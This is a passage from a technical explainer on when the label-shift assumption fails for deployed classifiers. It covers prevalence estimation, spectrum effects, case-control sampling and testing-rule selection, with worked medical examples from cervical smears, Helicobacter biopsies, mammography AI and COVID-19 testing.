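# Diagnosing when the label-shift assumption fails in deployment data

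## What label shift assumes and when the assumption is fair

Label shift occurs when classes are more or less common in the data a classifier is used on than in its training data, but the examples within each class look the same. For example, more patients may have pneumonia in winter, while X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as in summer, as do X-rays of patients without it. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift. When the label-shift assumption holds, a user can correct a classifier for a new setting without collecting new labels.

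Developers build or validate a classifier on labeled source data, then apply it in deployment to target data, which usually have no labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January, the same classifier predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. Since the classifier has not changed, the patient population must have. However, the clinic cannot determine the current rate of pneumonia without some assumption about what the source and target data have in common.

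Here x denotes the inputs (an image, a set of symptoms), y the label, p source probabilities and q target probabilities. The class prior p(y) is the share of cases in each class; for a disease, it is the prevalence among those tested. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) describes how the inputs vary among cases of one class. Label shift means that q(y) differs from p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every x and every class. Covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x), so a given set of symptoms carries the same probability of disease in both source and target.

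Under label shift that last probability has to move. Bayes' rule for two classes, in odds form, is

q(y=1|x) / q(y=0|x) = [q(y=1) / q(y=0)] × [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)]

Under label shift, the proportion of each class changes, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. If a classifier flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 20% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate), a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:2, so a flagged patient has a 33% chance of being ill. At a prevalence of 30%, the chance is 66%. If the new prevalence is known, multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of target to source prior odds corrects them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) builds its evaluation of clinical classifiers around this adjustment, partly because developers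 often train medical scores on more balanced classes than a clinic will see.

Label shift and covariate shift therefore generally cannot both hold when the prevalence changes. If both held, q(x)/p(x) would equal q(y)/p(y) for every combination of x and y that occurs. With two classes, if any set of findings x occurs in both, the ratio q(y)/p(y) must be the same for both classes, which is possible only if the prevalence has not changed.

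### Estimating prevalence from the share of flagged cases

Usually nobody knows the new prevalence. Call it π, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. Everyone whom the classifier flags is either a true or a false positive, so

flagged rate = s × π + f × (1 − π)

and, solving for π,

π = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the classifier above flags 41% of patients in deployment. The estimated prevalence is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 30%. At that prevalence, 27 of every 100 patients are true positives and 14 are false positives.

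The assumption matters because the formula applies s and f, which come from source data, to deployment data. Lipton and colleagues explain that the classifier's output depends on the label only through x, so if p(x|y) stays the same, the classifier flags the same share of each class. The formula needs only these two rates to stay fixed, which is a weaker condition than full label shift.

Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, traces this confusion-matrix estimator to Gart and Buck in 1966. Epidemiologists know the two-class version as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study estimated the test's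 sensitivity as 0.941 and its false-positive rate as 0.031, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of it comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom tested positive.

The formula breaks down when s = f, since a classifier that flags both classes equally often carries no information about prevalence. It can also return impossible values. If the classifier in the example flagged only 15% of patients, the estimate would be −7%. Tasche names two main suspects in such a case: inaccurate error rates, or a change that was never label shift. (A plausible-looking estimate, on the other hand, is no proof that the assumption holds.)

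With k classes the one equation becomes k equations. For each possible output i,

q(ŷ=i) = Σ_j p(ŷ=i | y=j) × q(y=j)

where ŷ is the predicted label. In matrix form this is μ = Cπ: μ lists how often each prediction occurs in the target data, the columns of C hold the source error rates for each true class, and π is now the unknown vector of target priors. If C has an inverse, π = C⁻¹μ. For two classes the determinant of C is s − f, which is the denominator from before. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, solves the same system with joint probabilities p(ŷ=i, y=j) in the matrix, so that the unknowns are the importance weights q(y)/p(y). Developers can then use those weights to retrain the classifier. Besides label shift, BBSE requires that every class in the target data also occur in the source data, and that the matrix be invertible. It does not require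 an accurate or well-calibrated classifier, though a poor one makes the matrix nearly singular and inflates the error.

The main alternative is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from the classifier's predicted probabilities and alternates between estimating the priors and adjusting the probabilities to match. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) describes the two families as dominant and reports that earlier comparisons favored EM after careful calibration. Tasche proves that EM recovers the true prevalence under a slightly wider condition than label shift, in which the two class-conditional densities may change as long as their ratio at each x does not. EM too therefore depends on relationships in the source data carrying over to deployment.

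### The argument from cause and effect

Label shift assumes that p(x|y) stays fixed while p(y) changes. The standard justification comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper assumes that the mechanism, meaning the distribution of an effect given its cause, contains no information about how common each value of the cause is. If one of the two changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it.

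Many prediction tasks infer a cause from its effect. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and a classifier infers the intention from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction, and diagnosis from symptoms is another example. Because y is the cause in these tasks, p(y) and p(x|y) can vary separately, while p(y|x) depends on both and changes whenever p(y) does. In a causal task, where x produces y, p(x) and p(y|x) can vary separately, so covariate shift is the natural first guess.

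The argument gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change when prevalence does, but it does not show that the mechanism stayed the same. Schölkopf and colleagues point to earlier work by Amos Storkey on situations in which both change, for instance when the two data sets correspond to different values of a common cause. Age could easily be such a cause, because an older population may have more of a disease and its scans may also look different whether or not the disease is present.

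It can also be hard to tell whether a task is causal or anticausal. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a skin lesion is labelled by biopsy, the label would be the same, because the laboratory never looks at the photograph, so the task is anticausal. If a dermatologist labels the same lesion "benign" or "suspicious" by eye, the label could change, so the task is causal. Labels extracted from radiology reports fall in between, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image. In prognosis, unlike diagnosis, the features often cause the label. Flores and colleagues note that the label in such tasks often records the time until some event, and they set these tasks aside as needing different models.

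### What else has to stay the same

An anticausal task is only the beginning of a case for label shift, because a class such as "has the disease" is a mixture. If the disease comes in mild and severe forms, then

p(x|ill) = p(x|mild) × p(mild|ill) + p(x|severe) × p(severe|ill)

Suppose the classifier catches 96% of severe cases and 72% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 when there are three severe cases for every mild one, but 0.84 when the numbers are equal, even though severe and mild cases each look the same as before. Later diagnosis shifts the mix the other way, toward severe cases. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group of patients whose doctors systematically diagnose them later, so the same condition appears more severe on their chest X-rays.

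The class without pneumonia is also a mixture of healthy people and people with other complaints. If both pneumonia and other chest infections become more common in January, the X-rays of patients without pneumonia change, and the false-positive rate may rise.

How patients come to be tested affects the mix of cases among both those with the disease and those without it. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lung cancer screening program that widens its age range and admits people who have never smoked. The program would find some cancers earlier, and fewer of the patients with cancer would have marked weight loss. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious, so the benign lesions in biopsy data are the ones that resemble cancer. A classifier validated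 on those data will have a different false-positive rate on lesions in general, even though the task is plainly anticausal.

Changes in devices or labeling rules can also break the label-shift assumption. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment there produces different readings for the same patient. Recalibrating the measurements helps, but reweighting the data does not. Labeling rules can change even when the patients and machines stay the same. When the clinical definition of sepsis moved from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the criteria changed from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction, so the label applied to a different set of people.

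Butler and colleagues write that shifts in several components at once are "more common than not" in healthcare. They give no count, but their examples make the claim plausible, because most events that change prevalence among the people tested also change who gets tested.

### Five kinds of shift in medical imaging

Castro and colleagues sort these changes into five types. They distinguish the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, from the image x, which is an imperfect measurement of it.

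| Shift | Direction of task | What changes | Examples | Effect on label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | causal | the anatomy of the people examined | age, sex, diet, genetics | generally breaks it |
| Annotation | causal | the label given to the same image | labeling policy, annotator experience | generally breaks it |
| Prevalence | anticausal | the share of each class | environmental risk, case-control balance | is label shift |
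| Manifestation | anticausal | the anatomy that goes with a label | how the disease shows in the body | breaks it |
| Acquisition | either | the image of the same anatomy | scanner, resolution, protocol | breaks it |

In an anticausal task, disease affects anatomy, and anatomy affects the image. Label shift assumes that both relationships stay the same between training and deployment. Manifestation shift changes how disease affects anatomy, and acquisition shift changes how anatomy appears in the image, so either one changes p(x|y). The practical effect depends on the classifier. If a new scanner alters only parts of the image that the classifier ignores, its error rates don't change.

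Population shift is the medical-imaging name for covariate shift, so, as argued earlier, p(x|y) will normally change if p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Castro and colleagues consider it the most benign of the five for prediction, because a good enough model remains valid without adjustment. They regard prevalence shift as correctable with class weights. They see no general remedy for annotation or manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the change came about, and annotation shift may require experts to relabel some of the data. The types also occur together, as in their example of a brain-tumor model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients and then used with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners on a different age mix, which combines acquisition and population shift.

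### Sampling that depends only on the label

The label-shift assumption needs no causal justification when investigators choose cases by label alone, and at random within each label. The chosen cases of each class are then a random sample of that class, so p(x|y) stays the same even if the class proportions change. Case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with and without a disease in a fixed ratio, aim for this kind of sampling. So do machine-learning developers who balance their training classes by discarding examples at random.

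*Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) gives an example of label shift with real patients. The cohort was 1,295 people whose primary care doctors suspected deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein; 289 had one. All took a D-dimer blood test, which was abnormal in 94% of those with a clot and 62% of those without. The researchers then kept all 289 cases and drew random controls from the other 1,006 patients, at case-to-control ratios from 1:1 to 1:4, drawing 100 samples at each ratio. Prevalence went from 22% in the cohort to 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% in the samples. The share of abnormal tests stayed at 94% among cases and 61 to 62% among controls.

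The proportion of patients with an abnormal D-dimer who had a clot did change, from 30% in the full cohort to about 60% in the 1:1 samples without reweighting. Weighting the controls by the inverse of their sampling fraction restores the 30%. The confusion-matrix estimator also works here. About 78% of tests in the 1:1 samples are abnormal, and combining that figure with the cohort's error rates gives the correct prevalence of 50%. These results are expected because the samples come from the cohort itself, but they illustrate what the label-shift assumption implies.

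If researchers sample cases with probability p1 and controls with probability p0, the intercept of a logistic regression moves by log(p1/p0) and every slope stays the same, a result that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) attributes to Prentice and Pyke. In the 1:1 samples above, the shift would be log(1/0.287), or about 1.25. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves a corresponding result for selection on the features, which is that selection produces covariate shift exactly when, given the features, it does not depend on the label.

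The guarantee holds only when a study samples at random within each class from one well-defined population, and many case-control studies don't. Biesheuvel and colleagues warn that when researchers draw cases and controls from routine records, the controls received the definitive test at their doctors' discretion and may never have been suspected of the disease in the same way. Other studies recruit obviously ill patients and healthy volunteers, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". These studies overestimate sensitivity and underestimate the false-positive rate. The same review cites Lijmer and colleagues' analysis of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs tended to overstate a test's performance threefold compared with cohort designs.

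## Cervical smears and Helicobacter biopsies: when the mix of mild and severe cases changes

A sensitivity measured in a study that recruited its patients properly may still not hold elsewhere, because it depends on which cases of the disease the study included. Epidemiologists call it the spectrum effect when a test's sensitivity or false-positive rate changes because the mix of severity, subtypes or competing conditions differs.

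Doctors long treated sensitivity as a fixed property of a test and a disease. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, trace this view to an early article by Ledley and Lusted on probabilistic reasoning in medicine. Ransohoff and Feinstein challenged it in 1978, observing that clinical studies may include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, and so misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. Later writers called the problem "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "effect", because a test's performance can truly vary between groups of patients, even in a well-designed study.

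Barton and colleagues give the example of rheumatoid factor, which is in the blood of about 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis. A test that detected the factor perfectly would have a sensitivity of about 80% for the disease. In juvenile arthritis the factor is more common when the disease starts later, so the same test would find a smaller share of cases among younger patients.

### How the mix moves sensitivity

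Since ill patients are a mixture of mild and severe cases, p(x|ill) can change even when each subtype looks the same as before. If the severe share goes from w in the source data to w′ in the target data, the change is

q(x|ill) − p(x|ill) = (w′ − w) × [p(x|severe) − p(x|mild)]

Sensitivity likewise changes by (w′ − w) times the gap between the sensitivities for severe and mild disease.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. A hospital validates it on a sample in which 80% of the ill patients have severe disease, and measures a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. In a screening program where only 30% of the ill have severe disease, the sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705.

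If the false-positive rate is 0.10 in both the hospital and the screening program, and the true prevalence in the program is 20%, the classifier flags 0.705 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 22.1% of people. The confusion-matrix estimator, using the hospital's sensitivity of 0.88, returns (0.221 − 0.10) / (0.88 − 0.10) = 15.5%. This estimate is believable, but it is more than a fifth below the true prevalence.

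With these numbers, the estimate is about 78% of the true prevalence, whatever that prevalence is. A program could still use it to track whether the disease was spreading, as long as the mix stayed at 30/70. But if the mix drifted from 80/20 to 30/70 while prevalence stayed at 20%, the estimate would fall from 20% to 15.5%, and the program would wrongly report a decline.

### Cervical smears in 1,781 women

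Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, measured such differences in the Papanicolaou smear, in which a pathologist examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its precursors. They reanalyzed a French study of 1,781 women. Of these, 1,320 had come for routine smears, and doctors had referred the other 461 to a clinic because earlier smears looked abnormal. Every woman had the smear, a human papillomavirus (HPV) test and a colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix), followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Colposcopy and biopsy were the reference standard and identified disease in 355 women.

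| Group | Women | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 6% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 40% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| HPV negative | 1,244 | 6% | 64% | 7% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| HPV positive | 537 | 53% | 95% | 24% | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Under 35 | 981 | 16% | 89% | 8% | 11.7 | 0.12 |
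| 35 or older | 800 | 25% | 88% | 13% | 6.8 | 0.14 |

A positive test result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The negative likelihood ratio is the corresponding factor for a negative result. Following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues, Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" when sensitivity or the false-positive rate differs between groups, and "spectrum bias" only when the likelihood ratios differ too. With spectrum bias, a doctor who uses the average ratios will give patients the wrong probability of disease.

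To separate the two, they fitted two sets of logistic regressions. One set predicted the smear result from disease status and the women's characteristics, to show which of these characteristics affect sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The other predicted disease with and without the smear result; the difference between the two log odds is the log of the likelihood ratio. HPV status, study setting and age each had an independent effect on sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Smoking, European origin and education appeared to matter when analysed one at a time, but not once the model included those three. Only HPV status and setting changed the likelihood ratios in the ordinary clinical reading of the slides.

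For an informative yes/no test, the two likelihood ratios determine the two error rates. If a and b are the positive and negative ratios, the false-positive rate is (1 − b)/(a − b). Both ratios can therefore stay fixed only if sensitivity and the false-positive rate do too. Elie and Coste report that age altered the error rates but not the likelihood ratios, so they probably could not detect the change in the ratios from their data. With a continuous score, the likelihood ratios can stay fixed while the error rates change, and Tasche proved that this wider condition is sufficient for EM. The distinction hardly matters for estimating prevalence, because the confusion-matrix estimator uses the error rates directly.

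Using one setting's error rates to estimate prevalence in the other gives impossible results. In the referral clinic, the smear flagged about 73% of women. Combining that figure with the error rates from routine screening gives a prevalence of 104%, when the true prevalence was 62%. Applying the clinic's error rates to the women in routine screening gives −58%.

Some of this came from the pathologists. They did the clinical reading under normal conditions, where they could know the patient's history. Two other pathologists then read the slides without that information and settled disagreements by consensus. The clinic's false-positive rate fell from 40% to 23%, which Elie and Coste attribute partly to the missing history. With screening error rates from the same second reading, the estimate for the clinic is about 83%. That is still 21 points too high, but unlike 104% it is a possible value,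 so nobody would notice the error from the estimate alone.

Much of the remaining difference probably reflects severity. High-risk HPV causes cervical cancer, and Elie and Coste treat it as a marker of more severe lesions. That would explain why the smear detected 95% of cases in HPV-positive women and 64% in the others. The evidence is indirect because they grouped everything from the mildest precancerous grade to invasive cancer into one positive class.

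The women without disease differed too. Those in the clinic had already had an abnormal smear, so the group presumably contained many women whose harmless cell changes resemble disease. Competing conditions have the same effect in other tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure that kidney failure and pulmonary hypertension also raise. If kidney failure becomes more common among the people tested who don't have heart failure, the false-positive rate rises, even though marker levels in people with heart failure stay the same.

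### *Helicobacter pylori* in Portugal and Mozambique

Referral explains much of the contrast between the two groups of French women. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared 106 shipyard workers in northern Portugal with 102 hospital outpatients in Maputo. All had indigestion, and infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, was almost equally common in the two groups. Two experienced pathologists used the same criteria to look for the bacteria in stained biopsies from both groups. The reference standard was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

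PCR detected the infection in 98.1% of the Portuguese and 93.1% of the Mozambicans. The pathologists found it in 100 of the 104 infected Portuguese, a sensitivity of 96.2%, but in only 63 of the 95 infected Mozambicans, a sensitivity of 66.3%. A researcher who corrected the Mozambican biopsy results with the Portuguese sensitivity, and assumed no false positives, would estimate a prevalence of 66%, far below the 93% from PCR.

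Lunet and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in Mozambique because the patients there had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among patients positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans and 5.0% of the Portuguese had a mild density of bacteria. The researchers also checked whether earlier treatment to eradicate the infection had thinned out the bacteria. Although 30% of the Mozambicans reported such treatment, sensitivity was just as low (66.1%) among those who did not. Taking biopsies from more parts of the stomach did not raise sensitivity either. The laboratories ran PCR on frozen tissue in Portugal and preserved tissue in Mozambique, but this could not account for the gap, since sensitivity would have been 64% even if all seven PCR-negative Mozambicans had been infected.

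The pathologists could grade density only where they saw bacteria, so nobody knows how dense the missed infections were. If all the missed infections were mild, then 45 of the 95 infected Mozambicans had mild infections, and the pathologists caught 13 of them (29%). In Portugal there would be nine mild infections, of which they caught five (56%). The share of mild cases would then be 9% in Portugal and 47% in Mozambique, which fits the mixture explanation well. The mild infections in Mozambique may also have been harder to see than those in Portugal, but nine Portuguese cases are too few to tell.

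### Accuracy and prevalence across thousands of studies

If label shift held whenever a test moved from one setting to another, its sensitivity and false-positive rate would not vary with prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and one of these rates. Murad, Lin and colleagues looked for the same association in 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database (*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, 2023). They left out case-control studies, whose designers set the prevalence.

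Within each meta-analysis they sorted studies into four groups by prevalence. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. With those ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% at low prevalence would have a sensitivity of about 85% and a false-positive rate of about 19% at high prevalence. As with the smear results, tests tend to catch a larger share of cases where the disease is common, and also flag a larger share of people without it.

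An imperfect reference standard can produce the same pattern as a changing mix of cases, even when label shift holds exactly. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 10%, and is judged against a reference that is right 95% of the time in both classes, with independent errors. At a prevalence of 10%, about a third of the people classified as ill by the reference are healthy, so the test appears to have a sensitivity of only 64%. At a prevalence of 50%, it appears to be 86%. The apparent false-positive rate also rises, from about 10% to 14%. Murad and colleagues list imperfect reference standards among their explanations, along with severity, referral patterns and differing cutoffs, but they could not separate these causes with their data.

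For some diseases, the mix of mild and severe cases must change with prevalence, because the diagnosis is a cutoff on a continuous scale. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated such a disease with a cutoff of 7, as for fasting glucose in diabetes, and a test that measures the true value with some error. When they shifted the population's average to vary prevalence from about 2% to 50%, sensitivity and specificity each varied by 30%. When the disease is rare, most cases lie just above the cutoff, where a small error is enough to miss them. The test did much better in a second simulation with two well-separated groups of people. At a prevalence of 20%, its sensitivity was 98%, compared with 85% in the first simulation.

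Murad and colleagues sensibly advise doctors to compare the prevalence among their own patients with that in published studies, and to treat a large difference as a warning. But this comparison can miss a large change in sensitivity. In the *Helicobacter* biopsies, the two prevalences differed by five percentage points and the sensitivities by thirty.

### AI tools between screening and symptomatic patients

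Developers of medical AI often train a tool on one kind of patient and sell it for use on another. In *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*, Ngo, Niller and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast cancer detector, built for screening women without symptoms, on mammograms of 78 women who had come to a German clinic with pain, lumps or suspicious ultrasound findings. At the manufacturer's threshold, it flagged 14 of the 15 breasts with cancer and 30 of the 141 without. Radiologists reading the same images flagged 13 of the breasts with cancer and 1 of those without.

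Most of the false alarms came from dense breasts. The software flagged 26 of the 70 dense breasts without cancer (37%), compared with 4 of the 71 other cancer-free breasts (6%). This is the mixture argument applied to the negative class. Dense breasts made up half of the cancer-free breasts here, which produced an overall false-positive rate of 21%. If they made up a quarter, the overall rate would be about 13%, with no change in the rate for either kind. The cancers were probably easier to detect than those in screening, since more than half of those with a recorded stage had reached T2, the second of four size categories. The sample is small, the researchers excluded 1,517 women for lack of follow-up or biopsy results, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software. Ngo and colleagues also cite a Hong Kong study of symptomatic women in which AI software had a false-positive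 rate of under 4%, so a high rate is not inevitable.

Tuberculosis software goes the other way, from patients with symptoms to people without them. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that most earlier accuracy studies either used symptomatic patients or offered sputum tests to people without symptoms only if their X-rays already suggested tuberculosis. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, datasets that vendors put together may also contain more cases with obvious disease. The review *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* reports a pooled analysis of five community studies in South Africa, in which one program, CAD4TB, had an AUC of 0.85 in people with symptoms and 0.79 in people without. (The AUC is the probability that the software gives a random ill person a higher score than a random healthy one.)

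*PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* examines severity more directly. It compared X-ray software with PET–CT, a much more detailed scan, in people without symptoms. The software's AUC was 0.78 to 0.82 when everyone with lesions consistent with tuberculosis counted as a case, and 0.86 to 0.89 when only people whose sputum later confirmed the disease did. People who met this stricter definition had more lesions, and their lesions tended to be larger.

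The clearest figures by stage come from Galleri, a blood test that uses machine learning to look for DNA from more than 50 cancers. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* gives its sensitivity as 17% for stage I, 40% for stage II, 77% for stage III and 90% for stage IV. Overall sensitivity would be 56% in a group with equal numbers in each stage, but 35% in a group with 60% in stage I, 20% in stage II and 10% in each of the other two. The test was positive in 51.5% of patients already diagnosed with cancer, but in a cohort that took it as screening, it detected only 29.5% of the cancers found then or within the following year. The screening figure comes from an earlier version of the test and a different way of counting cancers, so the stage mix may not explain the whole gap.

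The false-positive rate differs as well. *European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress 2025* reports a rate of 0.4% in a screening study of people aged 50 or over, while *The development and applications of circulating tumour cells, circulating tumour DNA* reports 1.6% in patients with symptoms. With a sensitivity near 30%, using the screening rate for symptomatic patients would add about four percentage points to the estimated share with cancer.

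Screening can change the mix of mild and severe cases within one program. GRAIL (2026), the company that makes the test, reported that its trial of 142,250 people in England did not meet its main goal of reducing stage III and IV cancers combined. Stage III diagnoses rose, mainly in the first round, while stage IV diagnoses of 12 prespecified cancers fell by 22% in the second round and 26% in the third. Error rates measured in the first round may therefore not apply to the third.

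### Making the subtypes the classes

If each subtype looks the same in source and target data and only the subtypes' shares change, label shift still holds when the subtypes are treated as the classes. The user can then estimate how many people have severe disease, mild disease and no disease, and add the first two to get the total with disease.

A yes/no output is not enough for this, because a yes/no classifier cannot distinguish 100 mild cases from a group of 59 severe cases and 41 healthy people. It flags about 60 people in either group. In the worked example the classifier flagged 22.1% of people, which fits many combinations of mild, severe and healthy people. The prevalence would be 14.2% if everyone who was ill had severe disease, and 24.2% if they all had mild disease.

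Suppose instead that the classifier has three outputs, with these error rates in the source data:

| Output | Truly severe | Truly mild | Not ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mild | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The classifier flags the same share of each group as before. In the screening program, the three outputs occur in 8.5%, 13.6% and 77.9% of people. Solving μ = Cπ gives 6% severe, 14% mild and 80% not ill, which adds up to the correct total prevalence of 20%.

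The solution depends on the classifier being able to tell mild cases from severe ones. If it split its flagged cases between the two labels at random, the first two rows of the table would be identical and the extra output would add no information. If it separates them only slightly, the estimate is very imprecise.

The source data must also record the subtype, and often they don't. The *Helicobacter* biopsies had density grades only for the infections the pathologists found, so the sensitivity for mild infection, the most important input to the method, was unknown. There may also be too many subtypes. Galleri detects 80% of stage II lung cancers but 5% of stage II prostate cancers, so classes based on stage alone would still mix cancers with very different detection rates. Dividing fifty cancers into four stages each would make 200 classes, most with too few patients to estimate their error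 rates. If the disease is a continuum, the mild and severe classes will each still contain a range of severity, and the distribution within each class can shift too.

The negative class needs the same treatment, but its subtypes are sometimes easier to handle because staff record them for everyone. For example, they know which patients have dense breasts before they know which have cancer. They can estimate prevalence separately for patients with and without dense breasts, using each group's error rates, and combine the results. Elie and Coste recommend group-specific rates of this kind for HPV status and setting. Severity is harder to handle because nobody can record it before diagnosis. A published breakdown by severity would at least let users judge how much the mix might matter, and the STARD guidelines for reporting diagnostic studies recommend one. Murad and colleagues examined 92 systematic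 reviews, of which 14 discussed the spectrum of patients as a possible influence on accuracy.

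## COVID-19 testing rules and who reaches the classifier

The share of mild cases in a dataset depends partly on who gets tested. During 2020, health authorities changed their COVID-19 testing rules several times within months and published the dates, so the pandemic offers well-documented examples of rule changes that altered the data.

### How a testing rule changes the data

A person enters the data only by taking a test. Write T = 1 for the people who do. Among tested people of class y, the inputs have the distribution

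p(x | y, T=1) = p(x|y) × p(T=1 | x, y) / p(T=1 | y)

Take the whole population as the source data and the tested people as the target data. If the chance of a test depends only on the label, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so label shift holds, as it does in case-control studies. Bayes' rule also gives the risk among tested people with inputs x:

p(y | x, T=1) = p(y|x) × p(T=1 | x, y) / p(T=1 | x)

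If the chance of a test depends only on x, p(y | x) is the same among tested people as in the full population, and the result is covariate shift. If it depends on both x and y, both p(y | x) and p(x | y) generally change, so neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption holds.

Nobody knows who is infected before the test, so a testing rule can only use what people and doctors observe. *Identifiability and estimation under the test-negative design with population controls* (2020) models statistically who seeks a test, and assumes that infection affects testing only through symptoms. Such rules should produce covariate shift, provided the classifier's inputs include everything that influences testing.

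Suppose that 10% of a population is infected, and that fever occurs in 50% of infected people and 10% of the others. Everyone with a fever takes a test, and so do 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever (all take a test) | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| No fever | 50 | 810 | 860 |
| No fever, takes a test | 10 | 162 | 172 |
| Everyone who takes a test | 60 | 252 | 312 |

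Prevalence among the tested is 60/312, or 19%. Suppose a health agency uses fever as a yes/no classifier, with the 50% sensitivity and 10% false-positive rate measured in an earlier survey that tested everyone. Fever occurs in 140 of the 312 tested people (44.9%), so the confusion-matrix estimator gives (0.449 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 87%. This estimate is too high because the testing rule raised fever's sensitivity among the tested to 50/60 (83%) and its false-positive rate to 90/252 (36%).

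The risks are the same as in the population, 50/140 (35.7%) with fever and 5.8% without. Averaging them over the tested people gives the correct figure, 0.449 × 35.7% + 0.551 × 5.8% = 19%.

The agency could instead measure how common fever is among infected and uninfected people who get tested, and use those rates (83% and 36%) from then on. That works until the testing rule changes. If test sites start admitting 25% of people without fever instead of 20%, the true prevalence among the tested falls to 17.6%, but the estimate falls to 7.8%, so the agency would report that the infected share had more than halved. If the sites admitted 60%, the estimate would be −30%, which is obviously wrong.

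Averaging the risks still works under both of these changes, but it fails when testing depends on something missing from the records. Suppose the sites also admit people who have lost their sense of smell. Among people without fever, this raises the share of infected people who take a test from 20% to 40%, while the share of uninfected people who do stays at 20%. Given fever status alone, testing then depends on infection as well. Prevalence among the tested is now 21.7%, but averaging the risks gives 18.8%, and the confusion-matrix estimator with the survey's error rates gives 84%.

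*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that dropping features or condensing them into a yes/no prediction can make the covariate-shift assumption fail, whereas label shift still holds after any such reduction. A testing rule based on age, contacts and several symptoms may therefore produce covariate shift in the full records but not in the output of a classifier built on them. Selection on fever leaves the distribution of other symptoms unchanged among people with the same fever and infection status. Sparse joint shift, covered later with a simulated COVID-19 experiment, assumes this pattern.

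### Israel's public test records

The Israeli health ministry published records of every person tested for SARS-CoV-2 by PCR. *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms* (Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron, 2021) used the records from 22 March to 7 April 2020 to train a model that predicts the test result from eight yes/no features. The model reached an AUC of 0.90 on the final week's records.

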